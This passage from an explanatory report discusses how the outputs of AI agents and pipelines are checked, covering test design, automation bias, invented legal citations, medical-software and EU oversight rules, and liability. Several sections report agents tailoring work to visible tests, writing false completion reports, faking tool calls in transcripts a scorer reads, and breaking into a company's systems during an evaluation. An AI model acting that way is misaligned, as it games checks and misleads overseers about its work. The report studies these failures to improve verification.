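A fixed set of tests avoids some of these problems, because the same program gets the same verdict each time and persuasive wording has no effect. But people write tests with particular cases in mind. In one task that Stroebl and colleagues examined, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

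Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, asks agents to fix 500 real software problems and checks their fixes with tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least about 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because it focused on problems that models failed, the audit is weaker evidence of how often wrong solutions pass.

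A score can also depend on whether the testers notice cheating. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model exploited the test. METR did not consider either figure robust.

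### When the producer knows the test

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test's author wanted. In Wang, Qian and colleagues' *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents from written requirements. When starting from scratch, the coding agents could try their work on two example cases before the researchers tested it on six hidden ones. Eleven of these runs ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

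Much of that gap could exist because the hidden cases covered requirements that the examples left out. The comparison is cleaner for tasks in which agents improved an existing system, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Part of this difference is probably luck, because the researchers kept the version with the best visible score. But in 14 of the 25 runs, they found that the agent had tailored the system to the visible cases.

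Showing agents some tests still helps. On two of the tasks, giving them two examples instead of none raised the hidden score by 34 and 29 points, while two more examples brought no further gain. A company could therefore give its agents a few examples and hold back others to decide whether to accept the result.

The final reports in *AgentSWE* show the same asymmetry as the agents' own tests. Of the 61 reports the researchers checked, records contradicted nine that claimed the work was complete and none that admitted partial failure. An agent's admission of failure is therefore good reason to stop, but its claim of success still needs checking.

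Training may create some of the same pressure. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders reward reports that look complete, models learn to write such reports even when the work is incomplete. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its earlier o3 model. OpenAI then trained o3 to admit failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

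Agents can also fake the trace. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls. A program that compares a report with the trace therefore needs a record that the agent cannot write to.

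### What makes a check independent

A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose the pipeline that succeeds 10% of the time gets a second check that also catches 80% of wrong outputs. If the two checks miss errors independently, 4% of wrong outputs pass both, and the share of accepted outputs that are right rises from 36% to about 74%. If they miss the same errors, the share stays at 36%.

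The best way to make a check independent is to give it separate information. If two models from different developers both process a forged invoice, they receive the same false account number. A simple comparison of that number with the trusted supplier record works better than either model, because the record does not depend on the invoice.

Someone other than the producer should also write the specification, because a producer who misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in both the work and the test. For a related reason, Rosset and colleagues had their checker write its criteria before seeing the run. When a model wrote the criteria and scored the run in the same step, it tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. A company could likewise have its accountants decide what a correct invoice payment requires before an agent prepares one.

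Finally, the producer should not be under pressure to satisfy that particular check. Rerunning a pipeline until an output passes creates this pressure even if no agent intends to cheat, because whatever happens to pass is kept. A company can limit the number of attempts and examine a random sample of accepted outputs by a separate method. If it examines 299 accepted invoices and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted invoices are wrong, by the same calculation as for replayed runs. This directly measures the error rate that matters to the recipient, so the company does not have to estimate the pipeline's success rate or the check's detection rate.

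The sample stays independent only while the company keeps it out of the pipeline's development. Once engineers adjust the pipeline until it passes those 299 invoices, they need new ones to measure it again. Attackers can also adapt to the check by submitting many forged invoices and learning from each payment or refusal what it misses. A refused change of bank details should therefore lead to an investigation before the company accepts another attempt.

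## Can the recipient check, and who answers if not?

Every check needs someone able and willing to run it. The endpoint view assumes the recipient is, but a recipient may lack the knowledge, source data, time or motive.

Recipients may lack the knowledge, data, time or incentive to check an output, and more of one may not make up for a lack of another. A restaurant owner who asks a pipeline about import duties may have all the documents and still be unable to tell whether the answer uses the right tariff code. The manager who sees only an invoice summary knows how to compare two account numbers but has only one of them. An accountant with 10,000 invoices has the knowledge and the records, but would need 500 hours to compare them at three minutes per invoice. A lawyer can look up every case in a brief in an hour or two but may file it unchecked, because much of the harm from a mistake falls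 on the court and the client.

### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The participants had everything they needed to check an AI's answers. In a well-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which takes a few seconds to check.

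In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

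In a later experiment, some participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot had the right answer | Chatbot had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| **Later experiment, no payment or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
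| **Later experiment, payment and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their first experiment, whether the advice was right or wrong had a large effect by the usual convention (Cohen's h = 0.81). People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for people without it), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

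The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, since people who worked alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, it lowered their accuracy on those by about 27 percentage points.

Motivating people with both payment and feedback raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. But they still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than similar participants did without a chatbot. A 30-second time limit lowered overall accuracy but didn't clearly change how often people followed wrong advice.

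The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and the puzzles were designed to mislead. Professionals have training and more to lose, but they also make many such mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 45%.

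People also miss planted errors when no AI is involved. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008) describes a study in which Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers with nine major errors each to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, and training made little difference. One major error can be enough to reject a paper, so such a reviewer may still be useful as an endpoint check. But fixing only the errors the reviewer found would leave most of them in place.

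### How companies check

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. The main results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, but only 31 respondents said how they evaluated their agents' work. Of these, 74% used human reviewers, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules.

According to the paper's summary, 74% of systems "depend primarily" on human evaluation. But respondents could choose several methods, so the figure is the share that used human evaluation at all. It also includes both reviews during development and checks on live output, so a person does not necessarily check every result in those systems.

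In some of the companies interviewed, the agent suggests an action and an engineer approves it. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had people review some of the work. At least two teams sent outputs with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of those with high scores.

Many teams also limit how much there is to check. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some agents can only read data and write reports. Even so, the facts needed for a check may not exist yet when the output is used. One team's agent helps doctors get approval from health insurers. The team learns of a mistake only when an approval is delayed or someone loses money, so a careful reviewer could miss it when using the output.

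In 2025, Pan and colleagues recruited participants through conferences, an online course and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the industry.

A survey of UK business leaders by the market research firm GWI suggests that checking is less regular elsewhere. According to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 29% said they verified AI outputs most of the time, 31% did so occasionally and 36% cross-checked them with another AI tool. Fifty-six percent had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

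These figures need caution because the article omits the sample size, the method and whether respondents could choose more than one answer. GWI sells survey data, and its founder advises basing decisions on fresh evidence from real people, which is roughly what the company offers. The most interesting result may be that respondents disagreed about who is responsible when an AI-informed decision goes wrong. Thirty-four percent said responsibility was shared, 23% named the organization, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output.

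### Invented court cases

A lawyer can check an AI tool's citation in a court database that does not depend on the tool. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this. Lawyers often skip the check anyway.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to October.

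The database records cases in which a court noticed and discussed invented material, so it does not show what share of all filings contain it. Most entries involve people without a lawyer. They may not know that an AI can invent a case or how to look one up, but a lawyer should know both.

Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod rejected it in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A lawyer had filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not admit using AI until the court asked directly. The court found that she had used AI to draft much or all of the brief without verifying it and had then been evasive. It ordered her to pay $2,500.

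The court said in its ruling that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse for filing unverified AI output. It had earlier considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text. It decided existing rules were enough, because they already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

Looking up a case's name catches only some of these errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer can find a false quotation by searching the text of the decision, but someone has to read the decision to find a misdescription. The brief in *Fletcher* cited a real decision as reversing a penalty that the decision had upheld.

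More AI review is a poor substitute for a human check. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. After further filings with false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits.

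Unchecked citations also burden the court. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing applicants because of invented and distorted citations. UA.News' *The ECHR suspended a Romanian lawyer for two years* (2026) reports that the court spent considerable time checking her documents, and that a quick search of the court's own database could have exposed many of the errors.

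A lawyer might still take the risk if checking costs more than the expected penalty. As a rough calculation, suppose checking a brief takes $600 worth of time. In Vaquill's count of US lawyer cases with a recorded payment, the median was $3,000. If that payment were the only penalty, skipping the check would save money unless the chance of having to pay was above 20%. Suspension and a damaged reputation add to the risk, but a lawyer who expects nobody to check the brief may not consider them.

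### The test for clinical software

US law on medical software depends partly on whether the recipient can check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
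- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains the last condition. The developer should describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in validation. The professional should also see the relevant facts about the patient and any important gaps in the data. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review.

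The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. In its 2026 guidance, it says it does not intend to enforce the device rules on software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Reviewing the basis for the recommendation therefore matters more, because the professional may have no alternatives on the screen to compare.

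The test covers whether the doctor has the knowledge, source data and time to review the software's output, but not whether the doctor has a motive to do so. Software can therefore pass even if the doctor never carries out the review. In a pipeline, the explanation may also repeat an earlier stage's misreading of a blood test, so the doctor needs to see the original result.

### Human oversight in the EU

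Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

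The Act's high-risk systems include many used in recruitment and credit scoring, but an ordinary invoice pipeline would probably not qualify. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 also requires a specific check for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than a general duty of oversight, but the two reviewers could still make the same mistake if they look at the same poor photograph.

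The general duty leaves much to the developer and the employer. A bank could give a trained employee the power to reject any credit score and then expect 200 decisions an hour, which allows 18 seconds for each. The Act's emphasis on effective oversight gives a regulator grounds to object, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a detection rate.

### Proving a defect that the claimant cannot see

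When nobody catches an error in time, the injured person may have to prove what went wrong inside the pipeline. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes this easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence.

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient too much insulin. The patient normally has to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect harmed them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective.

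The logs may still be too complex for the patient to prove the case. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the patient shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The directive in effect moves part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which can probably inspect the system when the patient cannot.

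The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, so a claimant's position also depends on how and when their country does this.

The new rules would not help the company in the invoice example. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that isn't used solely for work. It does not cover money sent to a thief. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew them in 2025. The company would therefore have to rely on its contract with the pipeline's supplier or on ordinary national law.

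### What remains for a recipient who cannot check

A recipient who cannot check an output can ask someone with the necessary knowledge and source data to audit a random sample, which takes less work than checking everything. The audit puts a likely upper limit on the error rate but doesn't show whether any particular output is right. Audits can also give people a reason to check their own work. Suppose courts checked one brief in ten at random, always found any invented cases, and fined the lawyer $10,000. A lawyer who filed a brief with invented cases would face an expected penalty of $1,000, so spending $600 on checking would be worthwhile.

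Independent certification moves the check to a specialist, who examines the pipeline before anyone buys it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organization's policies and procedures, so certification to it does not show that a particular output is correct. A performance test gives more direct evidence, but the result may no longer hold after the supplier changes a model or a tool. The certifier should specify which version it tested and when a new test is due. If the supplier pays for the certification, the certifier has an interest in keeping its customer.

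Warranties give the supplier a reason to check. If a supplier promises €10,000 for every wrong payment, the warranty costs it an average of €100 per payment when the pipeline's error rate is 1%, and €10 when the rate is 0.1%. A supplier with a lower error rate can therefore charge less for the warranty, so the price gives the buyer some evidence of quality. But a buyer can claim only for errors that someone discovers. If nobody ever notices that a market report is wrong, the supplier never pays, and the warranty is worth nothing to the buyer.

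Insurance is useful when a supplier could not pay for a large loss itself. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018. Other insurers want less exposure to AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional forms for 2026 that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A company's existing policy may therefore not cover a mistake by its AI agents.

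Such a policy is hard to price because losses may not be independent. If 1,000 customers use the same model and an update introduces an error, they could all claim in the same month. The insurer cannot rely on premiums from customers without losses to pay the claims of the others, so it may limit its total payout or require suppliers to test updates before release.

### Verification as the scarce good

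In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that AI makes work cheap to produce but not equally cheap to judge. Verification therefore becomes scarce, and companies compete on their ability to stand behind the results. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini calls this "liability as a service". The customer buys the work together with a promise that the supplier will answer for mistakes.

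To make such an offer, a supplier needs enough capital to pay claims and enough reliable information to keep mistakes rare. Records of earlier failures help the supplier decide which jobs to check and what to charge. A start-up with an excellent model but little capital and no record of its failures may find it hard to compete.

Their model also explains why companies verify too little when they do not pay for all the harm they cause. In a simplified version, a company verifies a share v of its output at a cost of κ(v), which rises more and more steeply. Without any verification, the output would cause harm worth h, of which the company pays a share ϑ. If harm falls in proportion to the share verified, the company minimizes

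κ(v) + ϑh(1 − v),

so it verifies up to the point where κ′(v) = ϑh. Counting everyone's losses, the best point is where κ′(v) = h. Suppose κ(v) is €50,000 × v² and h is €80,000. A company that paid for all the harm would verify 80% of its output. If it paid for half the harm, it would verify 40%, and if it paid for a tenth, only 8%.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit trails all push companies to verify more, because they make companies bear more of the risk. This is less certain for insurance. A company has a reason to check its work if checking well lowers its premium, but if everyone pays the same premium, an insured company has less reason to check than an uninsured one that has to pay for its own mistakes.

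Verification is also scarcer for some kinds of work than for others. Proof checkers have made it easy for some mathematics, and a company can compare account numbers automatically. The argument is stronger for work that needs an experienced person to check it. Catalini worries that AI is taking over the junior tasks that give people this experience, so fewer people will be able to check difficult work later.

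The main objection is that compensation does not prevent irreversible harm, such as a patient's death from a wrong dose or the leak of a medical file. In the model, the prospect of paying does make companies more careful beforehand, but only up to the amount they can pay. If a supplier has €1 million in assets and no insurance, and an error could cause €50 million in harm, the supplier can lose at most 2% of that amount. Customers who could not be compensated need protection before the pipeline acts, such as a required check by someone independent or a limit on what the pipeline can do.
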